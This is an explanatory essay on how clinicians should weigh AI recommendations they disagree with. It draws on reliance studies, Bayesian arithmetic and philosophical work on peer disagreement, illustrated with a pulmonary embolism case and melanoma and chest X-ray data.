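# Explanations and disagreement between human reviewers and machine recommendations

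## What happens when a person and a machine recommend different things?

AI systems that support decisions recommend an answer or action, such as a diagnosis, a risk rating for a defendant, the refusal of a loan or a change to a piece of software. The reviewer is the person with the authority to accept, change or reject the recommendation. Often she would have reached the same conclusion anyway. When she disagrees, she can override the recommendation (decide against it), defer to it (adopt it because the system gave it, against her own first judgment) or look for a compromise. The sensible choice depends partly on whether she or the system is more likely to be right, and she usually can't find out how the system reached its output. Explainable AI is a branch of research that aims to help by building methods for showing why a system produced a given output.

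### A small clot in the lung

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) work through a case they drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in an artery of the lung. The clot is "subsegmental", meaning that it sits in one of the artery's small outer branches.

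The hospital uses PE-TER, a hypothetical system that advises on diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians have worked with it for over five years, and its treatment advice is about as good as theirs. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners). Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

The system is fictional, but the medical question is real and unsettled. Creager (2026), the American guideline on acute pulmonary embolism, recommends anticoagulants for every patient without an absolute contraindication, which supports PE-TER's answer. Dr. Parker's plan is also defensible. The same guideline puts low-risk patients with subsegmental clots in their own subcategory, because the decision to treat them may differ, and *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism*, a 2026 review, accepts close surveillance for selected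 low-risk patients who bleed easily and have no clot in the larger leg veins.

PE-TER works mainly from the scan, perhaps with the patient's record, and compares this patient with many similar ones whose outcomes are known. Dr. Parker also has the scan, but she has examined the patient, who looks stable, and heard the patient's worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, and for whom the full dose worked best. But someone with past bleeding and kidney disease isn't generally healthy. This mismatch is probably a slip in the paper, but it is a useful example. If a real system made that comparison, its recommendation would rest on the wrong group of patients, and Dr. Parker could not tell this from the words "full-dose anticoagulation".

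### Where the disagreement comes from

Dr. Parker and PE-TER both identify a small clot on the scan but differ on what to do about it. Pozzi and colleagues complain that most writing on the subject concentrates on diagnosis, where one party is right and the other wrong, and so overlooks disagreements like this one. They trace such disagreements to several sources.

One reason a person and a machine may recommend different things is that they have different evidence. Dr. Parker knows how the patient looks and what the patient fears, but PE-TER lacks this information. PE-TER, however, may have picked up a pattern across thousands of patients that no single doctor would notice.

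A person and a machine with the same evidence may still disagree, because they may weigh it differently. Even if PE-TER has the record, including the old bleed, it might weigh that bleed against the clot differently than Dr. Parker would. As the system takes in more kinds of data, it also becomes harder to find out how it weighs them.

Tolerance of risk can divide two parties who agree on all the numbers. R V, Machur and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots*, give a 90-day recurrence rate of about 0.8 percent for low-risk patients who take anticoagulants for an isolated subsegmental clot. Major bleeding reaches about 5 percent in some groups of patients on these drugs. There are no randomised trials, so nobody has a good figure for recurrence without treatment. Call it *r*, in percent. If a new clot and a major bleed were equally bad, and the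 drug added the full 5 points of bleeding risk, then treatment would be worthwhile only if

*r* − 0.8 > 5,

that is, if *r* were above 5.8 percent. A doctor who thinks a new clot three times as bad as a bleed would need only 3 × (*r* − 0.8) > 5, and would treat from about 2.5 percent upwards. With *r* at 4 percent, these two doctors would make opposite choices without disputing a single fact. (The sums are rough. The 5 percent is the top of a reported range, and this patient's own bleeding risk could be higher or lower.)

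Telling everyone to be cautious doesn't help because, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, the cautious choice is the full dose for someone who mainly fears the clot and monitoring for someone who mainly fears the bleed.

Finally, the parties may differ over values. Patients want to recover, but they may also want to understand their condition, have a say in the treatment, or avoid a drug they dread. A recommendation based only on the best average medical outcome leaves out these other goals. Talking with the patient might resolve this kind of disagreement, but more data on clots won't.

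The source of the disagreement matters because it affects what Dr. Parker should do next. If PE-TER lacked the bleeding history, she has a good reason to discount its recommendation. If it had the history and rated the bleed as minor, she may want to reassess the bleed. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that PE-TER's output could also move her to a third option, a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower bleeding risk than the full dose. Fixed rules (always defer, always overrule, always call in another doctor) leave little room for this kind of adjustment.

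### The possible outcomes

Disagreements over a yes-or-no question are simpler, and much of the experimental work uses them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a real embolism detector across 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with the detector in 84 percent of cases where it flagged a clot and 97 percent of cases where it found none.

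Once the truth is known, every such case falls into one of four groups: both were right, both were wrong, only the person was right, or only the system was right. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a short article on diagnosing skin cancer, gives real counts. In its data, 109 physicians judged whether pictures showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a system's answer and an explanation of it. This gave 1,508 diagnoses.

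| First judgments | Cases | Physician right in the end | Physician wrong in the end | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 795 | 58 | Under-reliance, of an odd kind |
| Only the system right | 359 | 199 | 160 | Under-reliance |
| Only the physician right | 146 | 82 | 64 | Over-reliance |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 | 131 | False confirmation |

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, as the physicians did in the 64 cases where they gave up a correct diagnosis. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, as they did in the 160 cases where they kept their own wrong diagnosis. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley called these failures the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and overriding wrong ones.

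A reviewer can agree with a machine often, and even decide correctly often, without relying on it appropriately. The system in the melanoma data was right 80.4 percent of the time, against about 66 percent for the physicians alone. A physician who accepted every recommendation would therefore have become much more accurate without distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones. She would also have been wrong in all 146 cases in which only the physician was right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) points out that a more accurate system does not necessarily get right every case that the person does.

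The 58 physicians' errors in the top row are strange because the physician started out right, the system agreed, and the physician then switched to the wrong answer. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might have caused this. A simpler possibility is that people don't always give the same answer when they judge the same picture twice, weeks apart. If so, some of the switching in the other rows is also noise rather than a response to the recommendation.

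Researchers disagree about how to label the bottom row. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer that matches a wrong recommendation as over-reliance. Another ten used a 2023 scheme that excludes cases where the reviewer already held the wrong answer, because that reviewer may not have relied on the system at all. (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about any case in which the reviewer and the system agree from the start.) The remaining two used a scheme that labels the bottom row "detrimental reliance". In the melanoma data, the traditional view gives 195 cases of over-reliance (64 plus 131), while the 2023 scheme gives only 64.

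### Why agreement is no proof

False confirmation occurs when the reviewer and the system agree but are both wrong. It gets less attention than open disagreement because nothing alerts anyone to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, consider these errors exceedingly difficult to detect.

Shared errors aren't rare, either. In the melanoma data, the physician and the system agreed at first in 1,003 cases, and both were wrong in 150 of these, or 15 percent. The rate varies with the task. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* (2026), the radiologists and the system agreed on the cancer's stage in 35 cases and were right in 33. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a diagnosis is right. A physician's melanoma diagnosis was right about 66 percent of the time on its own, and 85 percent of the time when the system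 agreed with it.

Agreement between the physician and the system would be even stronger evidence if they made their mistakes independently. The physicians were wrong in about 34 percent of the melanoma cases and the system in about 20 percent, so independent errors would have coincided in roughly 100 of the 1,508 cases, but they coincided in 150. Presumably some moles and melanomas look so alike that both the physicians and the system confuse them. On those pictures, a second look by the system helps the physician less than she might think.

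Jongsma and Sand (2022) also point out in *Agree to disagree* that two parties can reach the same conclusion on different grounds, or by coincidence. If PE-TER had recommended monitoring because it classified the clot as a flaw in the image, Dr. Parker, who believes the clot is real but worries about bleeding, would have felt reassured, although the recommendation gave her plan no support. Jongsma and Sand conclude that a physician has to justify treating an output as confirmation, just as she has to justify overriding it.

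People tend to be less careful when a system agrees with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams that could consult two AI systems while answering questions. When the team was wrong and both systems gave the same correct answer, the team switched to it 82 percent of the time. When one system agreed with the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5 percent of cases. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, expected to open the system's explanation after a disagreement, but probably not when its prediction matched the clinician's own impression. If people open an explanation only after a disagreement, it can't help them when the system agrees with their mistake.

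### Opacity and the kinds of explanation

When two doctors disagree, each can ask the other why. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, describes this as the normal way for equally experienced physicians to find each other's errors and blind spots. Dr. Parker can't ask PE-TER why it made its recommendation. Opacity means that a reviewer cannot find out how the system reached its output. Many medical systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very large number of learned numerical weights. Even an engineer with full access to those weights would struggle to find a medical reason in them, and Dr. Parker typically sees only the recommendation.

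An explanation, in the sense that matters here, is information given with a recommendation that is meant to show why the system produced it. Reviewers may come across several kinds:

- Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that counted most towards the output. The embolism detector that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied displays a heat map over the suspicious region of the scan.
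- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. PE-TER might report that it would have recommended monitoring if the patient had bled within the past month.
- Explanation by similar examples shows earlier cases that resemble the present one. Dr. Parker might get three past patients with small clots, along with their treatments and what became of them.
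- A written rationale is a passage of ordinary prose from a language model. It might state that a further clot would be more dangerous than a bleed, and that the patient's kidneys can cope with the drug.

Some of these would be more useful to Dr. Parker than others. A heat map over the clot supports a diagnosis she already accepts. The three past patients could be more revealing, particularly if all of them had healthy kidneys and no history of bleeding. The written rationale is closest to what a colleague would offer, but a fluent paragraph can give good medical reasons for the full dose without describing how PE-TER arrived at that recommendation.

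A common argument for explainable AI is that it helps people resolve disagreements with a machine. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme, Vayena and colleagues (2020) argue that it can do this whether the person or the machine is wrong. Researchers can test this claim by giving some reviewers a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation, then counting how often each reviewer follows the right recommendations and overrides the wrong ones.

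## How far should an unexplained recommendation move the reviewer?

A reviewer who sees only a recommendation can still ask how often the system is right, how often she is right, and how often they differ. On a yes-or-no question, she can use those figures to calculate the chance that the system is right when they disagree. But what she should believe about a particular patient also depends on the basis for the recommendation.

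### Who is right when they differ

Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases and the reviewer in a share *h*. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the system alone is right in *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases and the reviewer alone in *h*(1 − *a*). The chance that the system is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

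*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

With *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, the system is right in 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, of disagreements. A reviewer who is right four times out of five overall is therefore right less than one time in three when she and the system differ, because the disagreements contain most of her mistakes and relatively few of her successes.

Errors usually aren't independent, as the melanoma data showed, but there is a version of the formula that doesn't need them to be. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the two disagree. These cases divide into those where only the system is right (call their share *x*) and those where only the reviewer is right (*y*), so *x* + *y* = *d*. The cases that both get right count equally towards both accuracies, so the gap in accuracy comes entirely from the disagreements: *x* − *y* = *a* − *h*. Adding the two equations gives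 *x* = (*d* + *a* − *h*) / 2, and the chance that the system is right in a disagreement is *x* / *d*, or

(*d* + *a* − *h*) / 2*d*.

A hospital can find *d* by counting disagreements, even when nobody learns the correct answer. In the table, the accuracies stay at 0.9 and 0.8 and only the disagreement rate changes.

| Disagreement rate | Only the system right, per 1,000 cases | Only the reviewer right | Both wrong | Chance that the system is right when they differ |
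|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no shared errors) | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.26 (independent errors) | 180 | 80 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 0.14 | 120 | 20 | 80 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 (system wrong only when she is) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |

Shared errors favour the stronger party because they reduce the number of disagreements without reducing its lead. Between the rows for 0.26 and 0.14, the number of shared errors rises by 60, and each party loses 60 cases in which it alone was right. The system still leads by 100 cases, which is a larger share of the remaining disagreements. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. An answer that both give is right 97 percent of the time in the row for independent errors, but 91 percent of the time at a disagreement rate of 0.14. If the two parties are equally accurate, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is one half at every disagreement rate. Philosophers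 have this case in mind when they ask whether peers should meet halfway.

In real data the correction for shared errors can be small. In the melanoma data, the system was right in 71 percent of its 505 disagreements with the physicians, compared with the 68 percent that independent errors would have given. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21. The participants were right 61.8 percent of the time, an AI system was right 76.3 percent of the time, and the two agreed in 62.5 percent of cases. The formula gives the system about a 69 percent chance of being right in a disagreement, compared with 67 percent if errors were independent.

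A much bigger problem is that a single figure for all disagreements can hide a large difference between cases where only the system flags a patient and cases where only the reviewer does. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, the system classifies 90 percent of the sick and 90 percent of the healthy correctly, and the reviewer classifies 80 percent of each group correctly. If their errors are independent within each group, the system is again right in 69 percent of disagreements. But it is right only 20 percent of the time when it alone flags the patient, compared with 95 percent when only the reviewer does. Healthy patients are so numerous that even a low rate of false alarms produces most of the disputed flags.

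This reviewer should usually resist a flag and accept an all-clear. The radiologists that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed tended to do the same, and in the first year they rejected about 30 percent of the clots the detector flagged. The arithmetic suggests that some of this resistance may have been sensible, but not how much.

### One patient and one flag

A reviewer usually has some sense of how likely an answer is, not just a yes or a no. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 5 percent chance that the patient has a disease. The system then flags the image. It flags 90 percent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of patients without it (its specificity).

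Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 5 percent chance that a patient is sick is odds of 1 to 19. The system flags 90 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, so a flag is nine times as likely if the patient is sick. This factor of nine is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by it gives 9 to 19, or a 32 percent chance that a flagged patient is sick.

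But 9 is the right multiplier only if the flag is independent of what the radiologist has already taken into account. Suppose 1 percent of patients at this clinic have the disease, and she raised her estimate to 5 percent because of a faint shadow. If the system mostly responds to such shadows, it will flag many healthy patients who have them. Say it flags 80 percent of the sick patients with such a shadow and 40 percent of the healthy ones. The likelihood ratio for her patient is then 2, the odds become 2 to 19, and the chance rises only to 9.5 percent. If she multiplied by 9, she would count the shadow twice. The published specificity could still be accurate, because it is an average over all healthy patients, most of whom have no shadow.

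Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what this mistake costs. They split the benefit of advice into the value of what the system adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for using it badly. An ideal reasoner never loses by receiving more information, because she can always ignore it. A person who double-counts can lose, even when the advice is informative. In their model the result depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the system's information that is redundant given what the person knows:

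- With little overlap, advice helps even someone who double-counts.
- With a moderate amount, a weak system makes the person worse and only a strong one makes her better.
- With a lot of overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the decision should go to the person alone or, once the system is good enough, to the system alone.

They also show that the overlap stays roughly constant as a system improves, as long as it draws on the same pool of sources. So a better system doesn't necessarily bring more independent evidence.

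This appears to conflict with the earlier table, where shared errors gave the reviewer more reason to side with the system. The two cases differ in how well she reads the evidence. The 9.5 percent figure assumes that 5 percent was a sound estimate for a patient with this shadow. If she tends to underrate such shadows and the system doesn't, its flag is evidence that she has misread this one. She should then move further, perhaps all the way to the system's assessment, even though it had no information that she lacked.

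Without an explanation, the reviewer can't tell which of these situations she is in. The system may have picked up a texture that she can't see, responded to the shadow she has already taken into account, or weighed that shadow better than she did, and the flag on her screen looks the same in each case. Knowing the system's overall accuracy doesn't help much. Kovach and colleagues point out that she needs the rates at which the system flags sick and healthy patients *given what she has already seen*. If nothing restricts those rates, Bayes' rule allows the flag to move her from any probability to any other, as long as neither is 0 or 100 percent.

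In principle, a hospital could estimate the right multiplier from its records. It would take the past patients to whom this radiologist gave about 5 percent, and compare how often the system flagged those who turned out to be sick and those who didn't. This would take account of both the overlap and her own misreadings. It would also require her to write down a probability before seeing the system's answer, for many patients whose outcomes later became clear. (General accuracy figures for a subgroup of patients are easier to get, but they don't control for what she saw.)

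### When to act

The radiologist must also decide what to do, and for that she needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Let *benefit* be what a sick patient gains from a further test, and *harm* what a healthy patient loses by having it. If *p* is the chance of disease, testing is worthwhile when *p* × benefit exceeds (1 − *p*) × harm, that is, when

*p* > harm / (harm + benefit).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold for ordering the test is 10 percent. With a likelihood ratio of 9, the probability is 32 percent, so the radiologist should order the test. With a ratio of 2, the probability is 9.5 percent, so she should not, although this is close enough to the threshold that few people would blame her for ordering it anyway. The part of the system's working that she can't see could therefore change whether the patient gets the test.

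Even at 32 percent, she thinks the system is probably wrong. She is still right to order the test, because a one-in-three chance of disease more than justifies it. Someone who saw only the order might conclude that she had deferred to the system, but she kept her own opinion of the diagnosis and acted on the risk.

Thresholds vary widely between tasks. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, use a 3 percent risk of cancer as the threshold for referring a patient to a specialist, following NICE, the English body that issues clinical guidelines. By the formula above, this corresponds to valuing the benefit of referring a patient with cancer at about 32 times the harm of referring one without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, inferred from radiologists'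 follow-up recommendations on chest X-rays that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which puts the threshold at one third.

When the threshold for referral is low, a large disagreement about risk may make no practical difference. If a family doctor puts the risk of cancer at 20 percent and a calculator gives 8 percent, both figures support a referral. A disagreement between 2 and 4 percent would matter more, because the threshold could fall between them.

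### How far family doctors move

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, measured how far doctors actually shift. They gave 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England 20 descriptions of invented patients with symptoms that could point to bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP estimated how many out of 100 similar patients would have the disease. The GP then saw the estimate of QCancer, an established risk calculator, and could revise the answer. The researchers measured the revision by the *weight of advice*:

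(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A GP whose estimate starts at 10 percent and moves to 20 percent after seeing a recommendation of 30 percent has given the recommendation a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the GP ignores the recommendation and 1 if the GP adopts it completely.

GPs gave the calculator's figure an average weight of 0.54. That is high compared with earlier experiments, many of them with students and low stakes, in which people usually stayed closer to their own answer than to the advice. Although the average is near one half, GPs mostly favored one figure over the other. They ignored the calculator in 29 percent of their responses and adopted its figure exactly in 27 percent, and only 12 percent of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

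Pálfi and colleagues found that the further the calculator's estimate was from a GP's own, the further the GP moved, by about 0.67 percentage points for each extra point of distance. This rate fell only slightly at large distances. They did not find the reversal predicted by one theory, in which people move less, in absolute terms, once advice gets far enough from their own view. GPs who were more certain of their first estimate moved less. The participants may have been unusually receptive, because they had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms.

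It is harder to say whether the GPs moved far enough. The researchers think the best weight was probably close to 1. That is plausible for this experiment, because they built the descriptions only from facts that QCancer takes into account, so the GPs had almost nothing to add. A better reading of the same facts should replace a worse one rather than be combined with it. In a real consultation, the GP can see and question the patient, so a lower weight might be right.

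The shifts in estimated risk, about 10 percentage points on average, rarely reversed a decision. Kostopoulou and colleagues, reporting on the same experiment, found that the GPs changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26 percent of the time, but switched their decision only 3 percent of the time. Their decisions did match the 3 percent referral threshold more often after the change. The calculator had the most effect on GPs who had underestimated the risk, which fits a task where missing a cancer is much worse than making an unnecessary referral.

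### Radiologists who count the X-ray twice

The weight of advice can't reveal double-counting because it measures how far someone moved, not whether the advice contained anything new. Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment, first reported in 2023, to separate the two. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw a system's estimated probabilities of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The system used only the X-ray. Sixty-eight of the radiologists assessed the same patients both with and without the system's predictions, and some waited at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

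The system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates were about 18 percent closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy didn't improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the system was confident that a condition was absent and reduced accuracy when it gave an intermediate probability, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history did improve the radiologists' average accuracy, so they were able to use information that the system lacked.

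To explain this, the researchers fitted an equation for how a radiologist's final odds depend on the system and on her own first judgment:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + *d* × log(own odds).

Here *d* is a weight, not the disagreement rate. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what she has already seen. The best fit to the radiologists' behaviour had *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and a ratio that did not account for what they had already seen. They gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

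Underweighting can't explain the damage by itself. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough does at least as well as she would without the system. Double-counting, however, can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition shows up on 15 percent of X-rays, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 60 percent chance of it, and the system gives 30 percent. If she treats the prediction as a separate piece of evidence, she will raise her estimate because 30 is above the usual 15. But an X-ray that showed the condition would probably have produced a much higher number than 30, so she should lower her estimate.

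Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the prediction as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and seeing the prediction made them less accurate in those cases. They became more accurate in the 25 percent where the assumption pointed in the right direction without overstating the evidence. In the remaining half, where it pointed in the right direction but overstated the evidence, they became slightly less accurate.

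The two mistakes can also offset each other. With these average weights, the radiologist who started at 5 percent and saw a flag with a nominal likelihood ratio of 9 would end at about 12 percent. That is close to the correct 9.5 percent if the true ratio was 2, though more or less by luck, and far below the correct 32 percent if it was 9.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the system alone. That conclusion depends on the system, a 2019 image classifier, and on how people used it. A stronger classifier would change how cases should be divided between the two, but its output would still be based on the same X-ray the radiologist sees.

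### Later evidence

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more with the predictions. This is consistent with the arithmetic above. If a radiologist estimates a 5 percent chance of disease for patients who turn out to be sick 20 percent of the time, she will reach the wrong answer even with the right likelihood ratio.

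In an experiment with photographs, Kovach and colleagues also found that people underweight AI advice, this time with lay participants and a system that gave only a verdict ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21"). They fitted a similar equation to more than 60,000 judgments and got a weight of 0.51 on the recommendation and 0.78 on the participant's own view. With the advice, participants' accuracy rose to 66.2 percent, still about 10 points below the system's.

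But a single pair of weights describes the participants poorly. When they were almost sure that someone was under 21 and the system said over 21, their average estimate of the chance that the person was over 21 jumped from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. When they leaned only slightly against the system's answer, their estimate moved by about 8 points. Bayes' rule with the system's overall accuracy rates gives nearly the reverse pattern, with a rise from 2.5 to only about 7 percent but from 45 to about 69 percent. The big jumps may have been reasonable, because people who are right 62 percent of the time should seldom be 97.5 percent sure, and the system's contradiction may have reminded them of that.

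Half of the participants received the system's accuracy figures, including how often it was right about people over and under 21, but they changed their answers about as much as the others did. Pálfi and colleagues had also found that telling GPs how QCancer was built and how well it performed had no detectable effect on their revisions, though many of those GPs may already have trusted such calculators. The figures given to the people judging photographs didn't show how much the system's answer added to what they could already tell from the face.

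## Is the system a peer, an authority or an instrument?

A reviewer who knows a system's accuracy figures is still unsure how much weight to give a particular recommendation. Philosophers have approached this problem by asking what kind of source she is dealing with. An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed and reliable on a question as she is. An *epistemic authority* is a source so much better placed to answer the question that its word carries special weight in deciding what to believe. An instrument, such as a thermometer, gives a reading that its user has to interpret. A reviewer might reasonably move halfway toward a peer's view, follow an authority, and treat an instrument's reading as one piece of evidence among several.

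### Two answers to a restaurant bill

In 2007 the philosopher David Christensen described a group of friends who split a restaurant bill equally. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. Both can see the bill, both have been equally good at such sums in the past, and neither is drunk or tired. Christensen thinks the first diner should become much less confident in $43, and about as confident in $45, because nothing except her own disputed sum suggests that her friend made the mistake.

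Adam Elga defended a general version of this in the same year, called the *equal weight view*. Before any disagreement, a person estimates how likely she is to be right if she and another person disagree. For a peer, the estimate is one half, and she should keep that estimate when they do disagree. Otherwise she could blame every disagreement on the other person's mistakes and eventually conclude that she is the better calculator without ever checking a bill.

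Thomas Kelly objects that this discards the evidence the two people started with. Suppose two equally good forecasters study the same weather data, which in fact support a 20 percent chance of rain. One forecasts 20 percent and the other 80. On the equal weight view both should move to 50, so the forecaster who read the data correctly has to move just as far as the one who misread them. Kelly holds that the data still count, alongside the fact that two competent people read them differently, and that together they support a figure below 50. The obvious reply is that neither forecaster can tell which of them misread the data. Kelly can accept this and still be right about what the evidence supports, but it does make his view hard to use as a guide. (The diners have an easier way out, since they can redo the sum on a phone.)

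### The dermatologist and the classifier

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens brought this debate into medicine in 2020. In their example, a dermatologist concludes with a confidence of 0.8 that a patient has one skin disease, and a classifier gives a different disease with about the same confidence. She can't find out why the classifier disagrees. The two figures may not mean the same thing, because neural networks are often overconfident and people's reports of their own confidence are unreliable in other ways. If both figures were accurate, she could compare them. As things are, Grote and Berens think she can only keep her diagnosis or defer. They think the equal weight view favours deferring and the opposing "steadfast" view favours keeping her diagnosis, and they call the result a stalemate.

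Giving both opinions equal weight does not by itself justify deferring. If the dermatologist and the system each assign 0.8 to their own diagnosis and 0.2 to the other's, the average is 0.5 for each disease. The dermatologist should then favour neither diagnosis, which is a reason to order another test or consult a senior colleague. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes such averaging as one version of a "peer model" of collaboration. In the other version, the algorithm serves as a second medical opinion.

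Grote and Berens describe a pressure on the dermatologist to defer more than they recommend deferring, although Pozzi and colleagues present them as defenders of deference. Pozzi and colleagues rely on a remark that deferring seems reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Grote and Berens offer this as something one might argue, and apply it especially to novices. They add that a person should defer only to a source she can recognise as better placed than herself, and that opacity and overconfidence currently prevent a clinician from assessing whether the algorithm is such a source. They conclude that deferring, however tempting, lacks proper support.

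Equal confidence is also a poor sign that two parties are peers. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, a 2020 study of melanoma images, reports average confidence of 65 percent for both the dermatologists and the classifier. But the classifier alone was right in 27 percent of cases and the dermatologist alone in only 10 percent, so the classifier was right in more than 70 percent of their disagreements and the two weren't peers. The classifier was right about 82 percent of the time overall, which makes it underconfident, whereas the usual complaint is overconfidence. When it alone was right, the dermatologists switched to its answer 46 percent of the time, roughly as often as if they had treated it as a peer and tossed a coin.

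Even equal accuracy wouldn't settle whether the system is a peer. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a 2026 article, points out that a doctor's errors are mostly peculiar to that doctor, while a system's errors affect whole groups of patients in every institution that runs the same model. A classifier could match a dermatologist's average accuracy and still be far less accurate than she is for patients with darker skin.

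### Does a peer have to give reasons?

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) argues that a diagnostic system is not a peer, however accurate it is. Doctors who give each other second opinions have similar training and settle their differences by exchanging reasons. A diagnostic system neither gives reasons nor responds to them. A doctor who disagrees with it therefore has a burden of proof she can't meet, because she may not ignore the output and can't argue with it. Kempt and Nagel conclude that the doctor and the system can't resolve the disagreement responsibly.

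One premise is that peers exchange reasons. They usually do, but the case for taking a peer's dissent seriously doesn't depend on it. Christensen's diner should lose confidence in $43 before the two friends compare their working, because the other friend is equally reliable and has the same bill. Kempt and Nagel's own example supports this. A physician asks a trusted colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. That may be right, but she should surely be less confident in her own diagnosis than she was before she asked, because the colleague's death doesn't change the evidence that the disagreement provides.

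Another premise is that the system gives no reasons. Kempt and Nagel were writing mainly about pattern-detecting classifiers and add-on tools such as LIME, which estimates which features of an input most affected the output. They argue that a doctor looking at LIME's output has to supply the reasons herself. Current language models, however, can cite findings, answer an objection and revise a recommendation. These answers are hard to dismiss on Kempt and Nagel's own account of human reasons, in which a doctor explains a diagnosis by pointing to the evidence and theories that support it, not by reporting her mental processes. By that standard, a rationale that cites the right evidence offers a reason whether or not it describes what produced the output.

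A language model may not respond to reasons the way a colleague does. Kempt and Nagel warn about a physician who adjusts a system's settings until it gives an answer she finds sensible, and so only confirms what she already thought. A physician who argues with a chatbot until its answer matches hers runs the same risk.

Their point about responsibility is stronger. A system can't answer to a patient for a wrong diagnosis, so someone else must. A hospital can conclude from this who should make the decision, but not what that person should believe about the patient.

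In a later article, the same two philosophers and a third allow that a person can sometimes disagree with a machine. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) sort conflicts by cause, using three patients at a breast clinic. In the first case, the conflict comes from the physician's mistake, because she copies down the wrong treatment history. In the second, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. In the third, the system finds early cancer where the physician finds none, and she can see how it might have reached that result. Kempt and colleagues call this third case a *meaningful disagreement*. It requires a system interpretable enough for the physician to read an assessment of the evidence into its output. She must have reasons for rejecting that assessment, but the decision is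 hers, and so is what they call the "prerogative to be wrong".

The classification is most useful in hindsight. At the time, the physician sees a diagnosis that differs from her own, and if the system is opaque, she can't tell whether it has malfunctioned or she has missed a cancer. To call the case a malfunction, she would already have to decide that she was right. Under the interpretability condition, a very accurate system that shows nothing of its working also couldn't meaningfully disagree with her, even though its output might be the best evidence she has.

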